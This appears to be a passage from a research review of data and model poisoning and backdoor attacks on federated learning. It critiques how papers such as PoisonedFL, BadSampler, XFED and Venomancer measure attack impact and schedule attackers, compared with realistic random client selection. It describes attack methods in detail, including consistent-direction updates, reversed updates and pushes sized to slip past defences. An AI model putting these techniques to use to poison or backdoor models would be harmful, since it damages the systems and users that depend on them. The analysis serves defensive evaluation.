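In the data poisoning attacks, compromised clients relabelled their examples, either by a fixed rule or with the class that a model trained on the attacker's own data considered least likely. Against plain averaging, each of them trained on 20,000 or 50,000 false examples, while an honest client had about 20 on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. In the model poisoning attack, the attacker trained the model in reverse, so that its loss on ordinary data rose, and then adjusted the length of the update to the defence. These are the best accuracies in percent:

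| Task | Clients | Clients per round | Rounds | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% compromised | Model poisoning, 0.01% compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The accuracies in the table come from the paper's introduction. For FEMNIST, the introduction gives losses of 10 percentage points from model poisoning and 2 from data poisoning, but the results section gives about 2 and 5. A 2-point loss from model poisoning would support the claim that the model still reaches high accuracy, but a 10-point loss caused by three or four clients in a pool of 34,000 would support it only weakly, as does the 9-point loss on Purchase.

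The losses were much smaller with a defence. Under norm bounding, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, no attack reduced accuracy by more than 1 point at these compromised fractions, and most reduced it by less than 1 point with 1% of clients compromised. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran the strongest model poisoning attack on each defence for 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of clients compromised, to test whether slow poisoning would succeed. Accuracy kept rising under trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, and fell by less than 5% under norm bounding. In the FEMNIST pool, 0.1% is 34 clients, which the server would select about 250 times in total over 5,000 rounds.

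### Best accuracy and final accuracy

The size of these losses depends on how Shejwalkar and colleagues define the impact of an attack. If $a_t$ is the model's accuracy after round $t$ without an attack and $a_t^*$ its accuracy under attack, the impact is

$$I = \max_t a_t - \max_t a_t^*$$

Each maximum covers all rounds of training, so a model that an attacker ruins after it has reached its peak counts as almost unharmed.

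This matters most for model poisoning against plain averaging, where, according to the paper, a single selected attacker ends all learning. On FEMNIST, 0.01% of the pool is three or four clients. The server first selects one after an average of 227 rounds if there are three, or 170 if there are four. In an invented example, the model has reached 78% accuracy by then and would have reached 83% by round 500. The attack cuts its accuracy to below 2%, about the level of random guessing among 62 characters, but the measured impact is only the 5-point difference between 83% and 78%.

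The chance that the server selects at least one attacker within the 500 rounds is 89% with three compromised clients and 95% with four. If a single selection ends all learning, about nine runs in ten would finish with a useless model. The measured loss would then mostly reflect how many rounds passed before the server first selected an attacker. This objection follows from the paper's definitions and parameters, not from repeating its experiments.

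The other two pools are too small for a compromised fraction of 0.01%, which would be half a client on Purchase and a tenth of a client on CIFAR-10. The paper does not explain how it simulated this fraction. If the CIFAR-10 simulation rounded up to one compromised client, the server would first select that client after 40 rounds on average, and the model would have needed to come within 4 points of its best accuracy in about 40 of its 1,000 rounds. If each place in a round instead had a 0.01% chance of going to an attacker, the first attacker would appear after about 400 rounds, which fits the reported 82.9% better.

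The waits are long because the simulated rounds include few clients. An attacker who controls 0.01% of the client pool first appears after about 200 rounds if each round has 50 clients, but after about two if each has 6,500, as in Gboard. With rounds that large, a model trained with plain averaging would hardly have begun to learn before the attacker appeared, so even its best accuracy would be low.

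Later papers have measured impact in both ways. *BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) used the best accuracy reached during training. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) averaged accuracy over the last tenth of the rounds, so a model ruined midway through training gets a low score.

### Restoring an earlier model

Best accuracy is useful because it describes the model an operator could still release if it had saved a copy after every round. An update multiplied by $10^{20}$ is easy to notice, because accuracy on any test data collapses at once. The server could discard the round, restore the previous model and draw new clients. In the FEMNIST simulation, attackers would spoil only two or three of the 500 rounds, so repeating them would add almost no training time. With 6,500 clients per round, an attacker with the same 0.01% of the pool would spoil 48% of rounds, and training would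 take nearly twice as long.

Restoring a model without repeating the round would save the accuracy reached so far, but any later learning would still be lost. It also does little against an attacker who lowers accuracy slightly at each appearance, because no single round stands out to undo. Limiting the length of updates is simpler because it prevents the sudden collapse.

### Whether sampling explains the robustness

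Shejwalkar and colleagues also attribute the small losses under the three defences to sampling. For norm bounding, the attacker's small share of the pool is enough to explain these losses, because the limit on the attacker's average total push, $\eta\tau MT$, does not depend on how many rounds include no malicious clients. In the 5,000-round test, with a server learning rate of 1, this limit is only $5\tau$.

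Rounds with no attackers also become rarer as the server selects more clients per round, yet under these defences the attacks did no more damage in larger rounds. A direct test would keep the attacker's share of the pool constant and vary only the fraction of clients that the server selects.

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, added 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones. On Fashion-MNIST, they varied the fraction of clients selected per round from 1% to 100% and found almost no difference in the damage, either for their own attack or for older ones. This is the expected result if damage depends on the average share of fake clients per round, which stays constant. However, the experiment doesn't test rare attackers, because even at 1%, a round has about 14 clients and some 92% of rounds contain at least one fake client.

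### Pushes that cancel and pushes that add up

An attacker who appears rarely can still do harm if each push adds to the previous ones. Let it appear $k$ times, and let its $i$-th appearance move the model by a vector $u_i$ of length $a$. Leaving honest updates aside, the squared length of the total movement is

$$\Big\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i \Big\rVert^2 = k a^2 + 2 \sum_{i<j} u_i \cdot u_j$$

If the directions are random and the model has millions of parameters, the products $u_i \cdot u_j$ are close to zero and the total length is about $\sqrt{k}\,a$. If all the pushes point the same way, each product equals $a^2$ and the total length is $ka$. After 100 appearances, random pushes have moved the model about 10 times the length of one push, while aligned pushes have moved it 100 times that length.

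Xie and colleagues found that older untargeted attacks lose much of their effect because malicious updates from different rounds cancel each other out. A malicious update raises or lowers each parameter, and they measured how often that direction flipped from one round to the next. They tested this on handwritten digits, with a trimmed mean as the aggregation rule and 240 fake clients. In MPAF, an attack that steers the model towards a randomly chosen one, the direction flipped for more than 35% of the parameters in every round.

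The Fang attack is designed to push each round's aggregate as far as possible from its honest value. Under this attack, about 10% flipped during roughly the first 1,000 rounds, when the model made many errors. Over 40% flipped during roughly the last 1,500 rounds, when the model was accurate again.

To estimate how much this weakens the attack, suppose that every parameter moves by the same amount in each push and that each sign flips independently from one push to the next. With a flipping rate of 10%, 100 pushes move the model as far as 29 pushes in a single direction would. With a rate of 40%, the equivalent falls to 12, barely more than for pushes in random directions.

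### How PoisonedFL keeps its direction

The attack of Xie and colleagues, PoisonedFL, fixes the direction before training starts. The attacker draws a list $s$ with one entry per parameter, each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and gives it to all the fake clients. In round $t$, every selected fake client sends

$$\Delta_t = \lambda_t \, (v_t \odot s)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The list $v_t$ has length 1 and no negative entries, and it sets how strongly the attacker pushes each parameter relative to the others. The number $\lambda_t$ sets the length of the whole update. The direction is not chosen to be especially harmful. Xie and colleagues rely on the fact that moving a trained model far enough in almost any random direction leaves it guessing.

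To look like an honest client, the attacker takes the change in the model over the previous round, subtracts an estimate of its own contribution, and uses the size of each coordinate of the result as $v_t$. It sets $\lambda_t$ to a multiple of the length of the full model change, initially eight times that length.

The attacker then checks whether the server is filtering out the malicious updates. It compares the current model with the one from about 50 rounds earlier and counts how many parameters have moved in the direction of $s$. If the attack had no effect, about half would match by chance. In a model with a million parameters, about 501,200 matches are enough to rule out chance at the 1% level. If the count is lower than this, the attacker multiplies the factor by 0.7, but never reduces it below 0.5.

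The main tests used the 240 fake clients and selected 10% of all clients per round, so a round of about 144 clients contained 24 attackers on average. The table gives the model's error rate in percent:

| Task | No attack, norm bounding | PoisonedFL, norm bounding | PoisonedFL, trimmed mean | PoisonedFL, Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2 | 90 | 89 | 75 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16 | 86 | 85 | 78 |
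| Purchase | 8 | 71 | 54 | 74 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| FEMNIST | 26 | 96 | 75 | 95 |

Random guessing among ten classes gives an error rate of 90%, so several of these models did no better than chance. On handwritten digits under norm bounding, MPAF produced an error rate of 31%, compared with 90% for PoisonedFL. The Fang attack was stronger than PoisonedFL on Purchase under a trimmed mean, where it raised the error rate to 70%.

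The defences did weaken the individual updates. According to the supplement to the 2025 conference version of *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Multi-Krum let through only about a third of the malicious updates on Purchase. Those were enough for the attack to work because they were consistent from round to round.

### From 240 fake clients to a rare attacker

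Xie and colleagues varied the number of fake clients on CIFAR-10 from 1% to 20% of the number of genuine ones. At 5%, PoisonedFL defeated every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME, a clustering defence unrelated to the client-selection method of the same name. Even at 1%, or 12 fake clients, the server would select at least one of them in about 72% of rounds.

Under norm bounding, these tests can be compared with the attacker described earlier, who controls 1,000 of 10 million phones. The table uses the limit $\eta\tau MT$ with a server learning rate of 1. The length $\tau$ differs between systems, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable.

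| Setting | Attacker's share of the pool | Rounds | Largest average total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 phones in 10 million | 0.01% | 3,000 | $0.3\tau$ |
| Long run of Shejwalkar and colleagues | 0.1% | 5,000 | $5\tau$ |
| PoisonedFL on CIFAR-10, 12 fake clients | 1% | 10,000 | $99\tau$ |
| PoisonedFL on handwritten digits, 240 fake clients | 17% | 6,000 | $1{,}000\tau$ |

Keeping a constant direction lets an attacker use its whole allowance but does not increase it. The attacker in PoisonedFL's main test had over 3,000 times the allowance of the attacker with 1,000 phones.

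Honest training may also undo one push before the next arrives. In the earlier model of fading pushes, the attacker with 1,000 phones built up an average of 22 aligned pushes when the half-life was 500 rounds. The same pushes would add up to only about 3 if they pointed in random directions. Xie and colleagues did not test long gaps between pushes, and honest clients probably reverse pushes faster once the pushes start to raise the clients' loss.

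In other respects, PoisonedFL suits an attacker who is rarely present. Its phones don't need to communicate during training, because they can all carry the same list $s$ from the start. Adjusting $v_t$ and $\lambda_t$ requires models from particular earlier rounds, which such an attacker seldom has. But Xie and colleagues found that a very large fixed $\lambda_t$ worked about as well as an adjusted one under norm bounding, trimmed mean and the median.

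Rare participation also makes some defences harder to use. Xie and colleagues tested a server that looks for clients whose updates keep the same signs from one round to the next. The server detected the fake clients until they began to flip about 8% of their signs at random, and the attack still worked even with these flips. Gboard phones return so rarely that the server would have almost no earlier updates from the same phone to compare.

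Another defence rescales the model's total movement since the start of training to a fixed length. This lowered the error rate, but the rate remained high because rescaling the movement does not change its direction.

The attack also depends on getting enough clients into the pool. Xie and colleagues assume that an attacker can simulate phones on a laptop with Android emulators. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator's device checks keep such clients out. The two groups therefore disagree about whether emulated clients can join, as well as about how strong the attacks are.

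### Harm without false data

*BadSampler* describes an attack that uses only real, correctly labelled examples. The compromised client trains on the examples in its own data that are hardest for a separate model, and the resulting update makes the shared model worse at everything else. In one version, the client draws its training batches from a pool of these examples. In the other, it learns by trial and error which level of difficulty does the most damage.

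The tests in *BadSampler* used 100 clients, 10 per round, for 250 rounds, with 5% or 10% of clients compromised. On CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, the attack lowered a small network's best accuracy from 59% to 40%, while ordinary label flipping lowered it by only 2 points. Under FLTrust, a defence in which the server compares updates with one it computes on its own clean data, the attack lowered it by 9 points. These figures use the best accuracy in any round, so the losses are not limited to the end of training.

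*BadSampler* did not require the same attackers to appear in every round, which makes its test more realistic than one with a fixed schedule. But when 10 of 100 clients are selected at random, at least one attacker appears in 42% of rounds if five clients are compromised, and in 67% if ten are. Each selected attacker also supplies a tenth of the round's updates. The attack cannot make up for a smaller share by sending larger updates, because it relies on looking like ordinary training.

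*BadSampler* classifies the attack as data poisoning, but the attacker has to replace the code that picks training examples. That requires control of the app, so the lower estimate of 0.01% of clients applies. In Gboard's newer design, the phone no longer picks the batches, but an attacker could still upload only difficult examples.

### Attackers that never communicate

The attack in *XFED* does not need any coordination between compromised devices. Each device first computes an honest update $\phi$ from its own data and then sends

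$$\phi - \mu \, \frac{\phi}{\lVert \phi \rVert}$$

If $\mu$ is larger than the length of $\phi$, the result points in the opposite direction. The device estimates a suitable $\mu$ from how much the shared model changed between the rounds it has seen, so that its update does not stand out.

Mouri and colleagues ran most of their tests with all clients in every round and 20% of them malicious. On handwritten digits, final accuracy fell by 7 to 81 percentage points, depending on the defence, and FLTrust limited the damage best. They also simulated 50,000 clients with 500 per round and report that the attack again outperformed the others in almost all cases, except under FLTrust. Each compromised device took part in only one of every 100 rounds on average, but the pool contained 10,000 of them, so every round included about 100 attackers.

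The success of an attack that tries to reverse honest clients' progress depends heavily on the fraction of clients that are compromised, $M$. Suppose every honest client moves the model forward by 1 and every attacker moves it back by $c$. The average movement is then $(1-M) - Mc$. With 20% of clients compromised, $c = 4$ is enough to stop training. With 0.01% compromised, $c$ would have to be 9,999, which any limit on update length would rule out.

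*XFED* also tested PoisonedFL, but its results differed greatly from the original ones. On CIFAR-10 under Multi-Krum, PoisonedFL lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points, whereas in Xie and colleagues' tests it reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. Under a trimmed mean, it lowered accuracy by 51 points, about as much as *XFED*'s own attack. *XFED* trained for 255 rounds and Xie and colleagues for 10,000, so PoisonedFL, whose effect accumulates over rounds, had much less time to work. The networks and the numbers of clients also differed.

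Working alone is a disadvantage for a phone that the server rarely selects. Mouri and colleagues describe an attacker that receives the shared model in each round, but a Gboard phone under the older system received it only a few times. A $\mu$ based on changes over such long gaps would probably be too large to pass as an honest client's. Phones could measure changes over shorter gaps if they communicated and shared the models they received.

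## Attack schedules in experiments compared with random selection

Most backdoor experiments fix the rounds in which the attacker takes part. A fixed schedule may help the attacker by avoiding the long gaps between appearances that random selection leaves. It may also give the attacker more appearances, or a larger part of each round, than its share of the clients would give it under random selection. The few experiments that vary the schedule suggest that convenient timing helps most attacks modestly. The attacker's share of the updates matters more, and almost every experiment sets it far higher than an attacker could expect in a production system.

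### The same average number of attackers on two schedules

Sun and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained a small network on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with about 100 images each, and selected 30 of them per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify about 300 images of sevens, written by 30 particular people, as ones. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled sevens by the same writers, so their training worked directly against the backdoor.

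The attacker controlled either 3.3% or 0.33% of the clients. Under random selection, the number of compromised clients varied from round to round. On the fixed schedule, exactly one compromised client took part in every round in the 3.3% case and in every tenth round in the 0.33% case. Sun and colleagues chose these intervals to match the average under random selection, so the comparison changes the timing of the attacks but keeps the amount of poisoning roughly the same.

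The two schedules gave similar results, though the fixed one was slightly more effective. This held both for updates of unlimited length and for a norm bound of 10. Sun and colleagues used the fixed schedule for their remaining tests to give the attacker an extra advantage and because a regular schedule makes it easier to see which rounds were attacked.

The attack schedules differ more than their results do. With 3.3% of 3,383 clients compromised, a random round of 30 contains no attacker 36% of the time and two or more about a quarter of the time. Attackers in the same round share one update, so a second attacker adds nothing to an unlimited attack, and the attacker loses more than a third of its attack rounds under random selection. With 0.33% compromised, the attacker appears in 9% of rounds instead of 10%, but one in twenty gaps between attacks lasts more than 30 rounds.

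How much the schedule matters depends on how quickly the backdoor fades. Suppose again that each appearance restores the backdoor to full strength, and that its strength then halves every five rounds. With 3.3% of clients compromised, the average strength over all rounds is 100% on the fixed schedule and 93% under random selection. With 0.33%, it is 58% and 44%. If the half-life is 500 rounds, the averages differ by less than one percentage point in either case. Regular timing therefore helps the attacker most when the backdoor fades within a few rounds, and the newer attacks aim to make backdoors last longer than that.

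The number of attackers mattered more than their timing. Sun and colleagues conclude that attacks become less successful once the attacker controls less than 1% of the clients. The task also mattered, since under a norm bound of 10 the backdoor became harder to implant as the number of targeted writers rose from 10 to 50.

The 1% threshold does not carry over directly to a large deployment. If the server does not limit the length of updates, the attacker mainly needs to be present in a round, and an attacker with 1% of the clients in this experiment would have at least one selected in 26% of rounds. In a pool of 10 million phones, an attacker would need about 10,000 phones to be present that often in rounds of 300, or about 460 in rounds of 6,500. Under norm bounding, which limits update length, the attacker's influence depends on its average share of the round, so matching 1% still takes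 100,000 phones.

Because the attackers in this experiment kept returning throughout training, the comparison shows how the schedule affects an ongoing attack, but not how it affects a backdoor after the attackers have left.

### Consecutive rounds and random rounds

Wen and colleagues ran their Anticipate attack and an ordinary backdoor attack on both kinds of schedule, and followed the backdoor after the last attack. The table gives the average success rates from that point on, in percent:

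| Task | Ordinary, consecutive rounds | Ordinary, random rounds | Anticipate, consecutive rounds | Anticipate, random rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uneven data | 64 | 48 | 68 | 74 |
| CIFAR-10, even data | 71 | 59 | 78 | 81 |
| Next word, Reddit posts | 11 | 11 | 28 | 31 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 28 | 27 | 37 | 30 |

The ordinary attack scored 16 and 12 percentage points lower with random timing on the image tasks, and almost the same on the text tasks. Anticipate did slightly better in random rounds than in consecutive ones on three of the four tasks. An experiment that uses only consecutive attack rounds could therefore show a much smaller gap between the two attacks than there is under random selection.

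This comparison isolates the effect of timing less well than Sun and colleagues' does, because the number of attacks may also have changed. For CIFAR-10, Wen and colleagues' text gives 30 consecutive attacks but a figure caption gives 100, and the random test had 100. If 30 is right, the ordinary attack did worse with random timing despite more than three times as many appearances, so random timing hurt it more than the table suggests. Anticipate's small gain could then come from the extra appearances.

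Wen and colleagues also chose the number of attacked rounds to suit the ordinary attack. They used enough rounds for it to reach a peak success rate of at least 95% in the consecutive test, and enough for it to have some success in the random test. This makes the attacks easy to compare, but the frequency is based on what the ordinary attack needs, not on how often the server would select an attacker. The random test fixed the number of attacked rounds at 100 of the first 500 for the image and tweet tasks and 50 for the Reddit posts, with exactly one attacker in each. Under real sampling, both the number of attacked rounds and the number of attackers per round would vary.

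Random selection can also force an attacker to change its method. A randomly selected attacker rarely has the previous round's update, so Wen and colleagues adapted Neurotoxin for their random test by estimating the most heavily updated parameters from the attacker's own clean data. Adding this version to Anticipate made the backdoor much slower to implant, but the final success rate was about the same as with Anticipate alone.

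The timing test in *SPA* kept the number of appearances nearly constant. A single attacker took part about ten times at random between rounds 2,000 and 2,100, in ten consecutive rounds at the start of that window, or in ten consecutive rounds at the end. In all three cases, the backdoor remained effective until training stopped at round 3,000. The test used only the SPA attack, whose computed trigger may partly work without any poisoning, so it is weak evidence about attacks with ordinary triggers.

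The main comparison in *SPA* used random selection for every attack, and success often depended more on the task than on the attack method. On traffic signs without a defence, all six attacks exceeded 96% success when the window closed, and the ordinary attack reached 98.7%. Neurotoxin was less successful than the ordinary attack on CIFAR-10 (64% against 67%) but more successful on CIFAR-100 (75% against 71%).

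Chance could explain such small differences. If ten of 100 clients are selected at random each round, a given client is selected ten times in 100 rounds on average, but the count varies between 4 and 16 in about 97% of runs. *SPA* reports one figure for each attack and task, without a range over repeated runs. A fixed schedule removes the variation in how often an attacker is selected, which makes methods easier to compare but hides how unreliable the attack would be in practice.

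### Attacking less often

*Venomancer* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) varies how often the attacker takes part in training. The attack trains a second network, called a generator, to add faint noise to an image so that the model assigns it to whichever class the attacker chooses. The attacker first adjusts the generator to the current model, then trains the model on the altered images.

Each test had 100 clients, ten per round, and lasted 900 rounds. In the standard setup, two of the ten selected clients were compromised in every attacked round. Nguyen and colleagues repeated it with attacks in every second, fifth or tenth round, and separately tried a single compromised client in every round. These are the backdoor's success rates in percent:

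| Task | Two clients, every round | Two clients, every 2nd round | Two clients, every 5th round | Two clients, every 10th round | One client, every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 96.6 | 93.0 | 95.5 | 91.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 96.6 | 91.8 | 90.7 | 91.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.8 | 100 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 99.2 |

Attacking a tenth as often lowered success by less than 6 points on every task. On CIFAR-10, it also raised the model's accuracy on ordinary images from 71.3% to 73.8%, which would make the attack harder to notice.

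In the last two columns, one client attacking in every round sends 900 malicious updates, while two clients attacking in every tenth round send 180. The attacker with two clients did better on three of the four tasks. Controlling a fifth of the clients in each round it attacked seems to have mattered more than attacking in every round.

Random selection would rarely give the attacker such a share. If two of 100 clients are compromised and the server draws ten per round, both are in the same round only 0.9% of the time, or about eight times in 900 rounds. The server would receive 180 malicious updates on average, the same number as with one attack every ten rounds, but nearly all would arrive one at a time, spread over about 19% of the rounds. So even the sparsest schedule tested favours the attacker, because it puts both compromised clients in the same round.

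The experiment also does not test long absences. The attacker keeps attacking until the end, so even at the longest interval its last attack comes at most nine rounds before the measurement. The attacker with 1,000 phones would face gaps averaging 34 rounds. As with other computed triggers, part of the success may come from noise that would fool an unpoisoned model.

### Chen and colleagues' test framework

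Chen and colleagues built a test framework called TFLlib to measure how much fixed schedules and other idealised assumptions exaggerate the danger of poisoning. The server selects ten of 100 clients per round and uses a plain average with no defence. Of the 100 clients, 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% or 10% are compromised.

The framework covers two image tasks, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, which run for 2,000 rounds, and four text and tabular tasks, which run for 500. The text tasks are sorting news articles by topic and judging film reviews. The tabular tasks are Purchase and Texas100, which predicts medical procedures from hospital discharge records. The six backdoor attacks are model replacement, a distributed attack that splits a trigger among clients, an edge-case attack, Neurotoxin, A3FL, and CerP, in which compromised clients coordinate so that each update looks harmless. Chen and colleagues ran all six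 attacks on the image tasks and all but A3FL and CerP on the text and tabular tasks.

They object to judging a backdoor by its success in the final round, because success can swing widely from one round to the next. Instead they average it over the last tenth of training. If $s_t$ is the success rate after round $t$ and $R$ is the set of rounds in the last tenth, their two measures are

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{t \in R} s_t, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{t \in R} (s_t - \bar{s})^2}$$

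where $|R|$ is the number of rounds in $R$. The average $\bar{s}$ shows how well the backdoor works late in training, and $\sigma$ shows how much its success fluctuates. This suits random selection, under which success in any one round partly depends on how recently the attacker appeared. In a 500-round run with one compromised client, the last 50 rounds contain about five of its appearances.

Chen and colleagues compare an ideal setting with a practical one and present the results as curves. In the ideal setting, several attacks came close to complete success on many of the tasks, with little fluctuation. In the practical setting, the results depended heavily on the task:

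- On Texas100, the edge-case attack worked at every level of compromise, while model replacement, the distributed attack and Neurotoxin stayed much lower.
- On Purchase, model replacement was largely ineffective. The distributed attack reached a high success rate at one level of compromise, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point.
- On CIFAR-10, film reviews and news articles, several attacks still reached high success rates.

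Attack success fluctuated strongly on CIFAR-10, FEMNIST and both tabular tasks, even for some attacks with high average success. Compromising more clients did not always increase success. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that attacks are unreliable in practice, but they mention no repeated runs, so some of the fluctuation may be due to chance.

They attribute the gap between the settings partly to random selection, but the experiment does not isolate its effect. In the ideal setting, clients have equal computing power, reliable connections and evenly mixed data, except in FEMNIST, which keeps its natural division by writer. In the practical setting, the mix of classes differs between clients, slower devices train less, and the server is more likely to reject updates from clients with poor connections. Any of these changes could weaken an attack. The appendix describes the same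 random participation for all attacks and mentions no fixed schedule for the ideal setting, so clients may be selected the same way in both settings.

Model replacement's failure on Purchase could be due to an update that was too small rather than to how often the server selected the attacker. The attack works by multiplying the attacker's update. Chen and colleagues exclude such scaling from their practical threat model, but their list of attacks still describes replacement as scaling up the update, and the paper does not give the scaling factors.

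The paper is also plainly a draft. It still contains a note from one author to the others, and it defers the results for untargeted attacks because they are incomplete. It also omits each attack's trigger, target label and share of poisoned data, so other researchers could not reproduce the curves from the description alone.

Even the smallest attacker in TFLlib supplies a large share of updates by production standards. One compromised client among 100 appears in a tenth of the rounds and supplies a tenth of the updates each time, or 1% of all updates on average. The attacker with 1,000 phones in a pool of 10 million averages 0.01%. The experiments therefore show that some backdoors work and others fail when the attacker has at least 100 times that share.

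### Schedules behind the published lifespans

The best-known durable backdoors were tested in similar simulations. The table's last column gives the number of rounds after the final attack that the published backdoor results cover.

| Work | Clients in the pool | Clients per round | Attackers in an attacked round | Attacked rounds | Honest rounds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, images | 100 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 95 |
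| Zhang and colleagues, Neurotoxin | 1,000 to 8,000 | 10 | 1 | 40 to 250 in a row | Up to 1,723 |
| Alam and colleagues, PerDoor | 100 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Wen and colleagues, Anticipate on images | 100 | 10 | 1 | 100 random rounds out of 500 | 1,500 |
| Dai and Li, Chameleon | 100 | 10 | 1 | 40 to 230 in a row | Up to 1,501 |
| Liu and colleagues, FCBA | 100 | 10 | 1 | 14 rounds out of 27 | 120 |
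| *SPA*, main comparison | 100 | 10 | 1 | About 10 random rounds out of 100 | None |
| *SPA*, persistence test | 100 | 10 | 1 to 3 | About 27 random rounds out of 100 | 900 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, standard setup | 100 | 10 | 2 | All 900 | None |

Every round in the table has ten clients, including those in the tests with random timing, so even one attacker in a round supplies a tenth of the updates. The large pools in the Neurotoxin tests do not make the attacker rarer, because the schedule puts one compromised device in each attack round regardless of pool size.

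The long observation periods are more useful, because a backdoor that survives 1,000 honest rounds after a short attack could outlast most gaps between a production attacker's appearances. But the experiment shows this survival only for a fully implanted backdoor, and a production attacker may never manage to implant one fully.

### What the schedules would require in production

To appear in a share $p$ of the rounds under uniform random selection, an attacker needs a compromised fraction of

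$$M \approx 1 - (1-p)^{1/n}$$

which follows from the earlier formula for the chance of at least one attacker. For one round in five and rounds of 300, this is about 0.07% of the pool. The table converts other schedules for a pool of 10 million phones:

| Attacker present in | Phones needed, rounds of 300 | Phones needed, rounds of 6,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round in 10 | 3,500 | 160 |
| 1 round in 5 | 7,400 | 340 |
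| 1 round in 2 | 23,000 | 1,100 |
| 99 rounds in 100 | 152,000 | 7,100 |

Many published schedules look achievable if the only requirement is that at least one compromised client is present. Shejwalkar and colleagues' estimate of 0.01% compromised clients for model poisoning means 1,000 phones in a population of 10 million. That is too few for a compromised phone to appear in one of every five rounds if each round samples 300 clients, but more than enough if each round samples 6,500. The objection that attackers almost never appear is therefore weak when rounds are very large.

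But appearing in a large round gives an attacker much less influence. In Wen and colleagues' random test, the attacker held a tenth of the updates in a fifth of the rounds. A production attacker who appears in a fifth of the rounds usually holds only 1/300 or 1/6,500 of the updates in each. With norm bounding and a server learning rate of 1, the 100 appearances in the experiment allow a total push of $10\tau$, where $\tau$ is the maximum length of an update. Over the same 500 rounds, 7,400 phones in rounds of 300 would produce an average total push of at most $0.37\tau$. With rounds of 6,500, the 340 phones that match the schedule would average at most $0.017\tau$.

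Matching the total push takes many more phones, and larger rounds do not reduce the number. The shortest Neurotoxin test, with one attacker among ten clients for forty consecutive rounds, allows a total push of $4\tau$. The 230 rounds that Dai and Li used for their striped-wall backdoor allow $23\tau$. To reach these totals on average over 3,000 production rounds, an attacker with access to a pool of 10 million phones would need to control about 13,000 of them for the first and 77,000 for the second. Its pushes would also be spread over the whole run, so honest training would have more time to undo the early ones.

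Spreading an attack over more rounds can weaken it even when the total weight is similar. In the main comparison in *SPA*, the attacker appears about ten times at a tenth of a round each, which adds up to the weight of one full round. The production attacker with 1,000 phones accumulates 0.3 of a round over 3,000 rounds. Suppose that pushes add up and fade with a half-life of 500 rounds. At the end of the experiment's 100-round window, 0.93 of a full round's push would remain in the model. The production attacker's push would never exceed about 0.07 on average, so the ratio between the two attackers would grow from about three to one to thirteen to one.

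These conversions assume that the backdoor's effect depends on how far the malicious updates move the model. Without norm bounding, one boosted update from a single malicious client replaces the model, so it matters only whether the attacker is selected in a round. A trigger that also works on an unpoisoned model would work without the attacker being selected. For attacks designed to work under norm bounding, however, copying an experiment's timing reproduces only part of the attacker's advantage.

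### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive test would use random client selection, production-sized rounds, a small fraction of compromised clients and norm bounding, and would track the backdoor until training ends. None of the experiments above does all of this.

The simulation would not need 10 million clients, because under uniform selection from a large pool, the number of attackers in a round depends almost entirely on $M$ and $n$. Researchers could draw that number from the binomial distribution with $M = 0.01\%$ and fill the remaining places from a smaller set of real users, such as the 83,293 Reddit users in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiment. Honest users would be selected again sooner than in a real deployment, but the attacker would appear at the right rate and weight.

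Computation is a greater obstacle. A run of 3,000 rounds with 300 clients per round requires 900,000 local training sessions, 45 times as many as each 2,000-round run by Wen and colleagues. With 6,500 clients per round, it requires 19.5 million. Researchers could reduce the computation by training only ten clients per round and giving the attacker's update a weight of 1/300. That would reproduce the dilution, but the average of so few honest updates is noisier than the average in a real round, and the added noise could itself gradually erase the backdoor.

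Three comparisons would separate the explanations. Researchers could measure the effect of timing by comparing random selection with evenly spaced attacks that have the same average number of attackers, as Sun and colleagues did. They could measure the effect of empty rounds by keeping $M$ at 0.01% and changing only the round size. The attacker's average share would stay the same, but 97% of rounds contain no attacker when $n$ is 300, compared with 52% when $n$ is 6,500. If empty rounds protect the model, the backdoor should succeed more often with the larger rounds. Testing every trigger on a model trained without an attacker would show how much of the success comes from poisoning.

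Under random selection, how often and when malicious clients take part varies between runs, so each setting would need repeated runs. The results should include attack success on the final round's model, which may be the one released, and average attack success over the last tenth of training.
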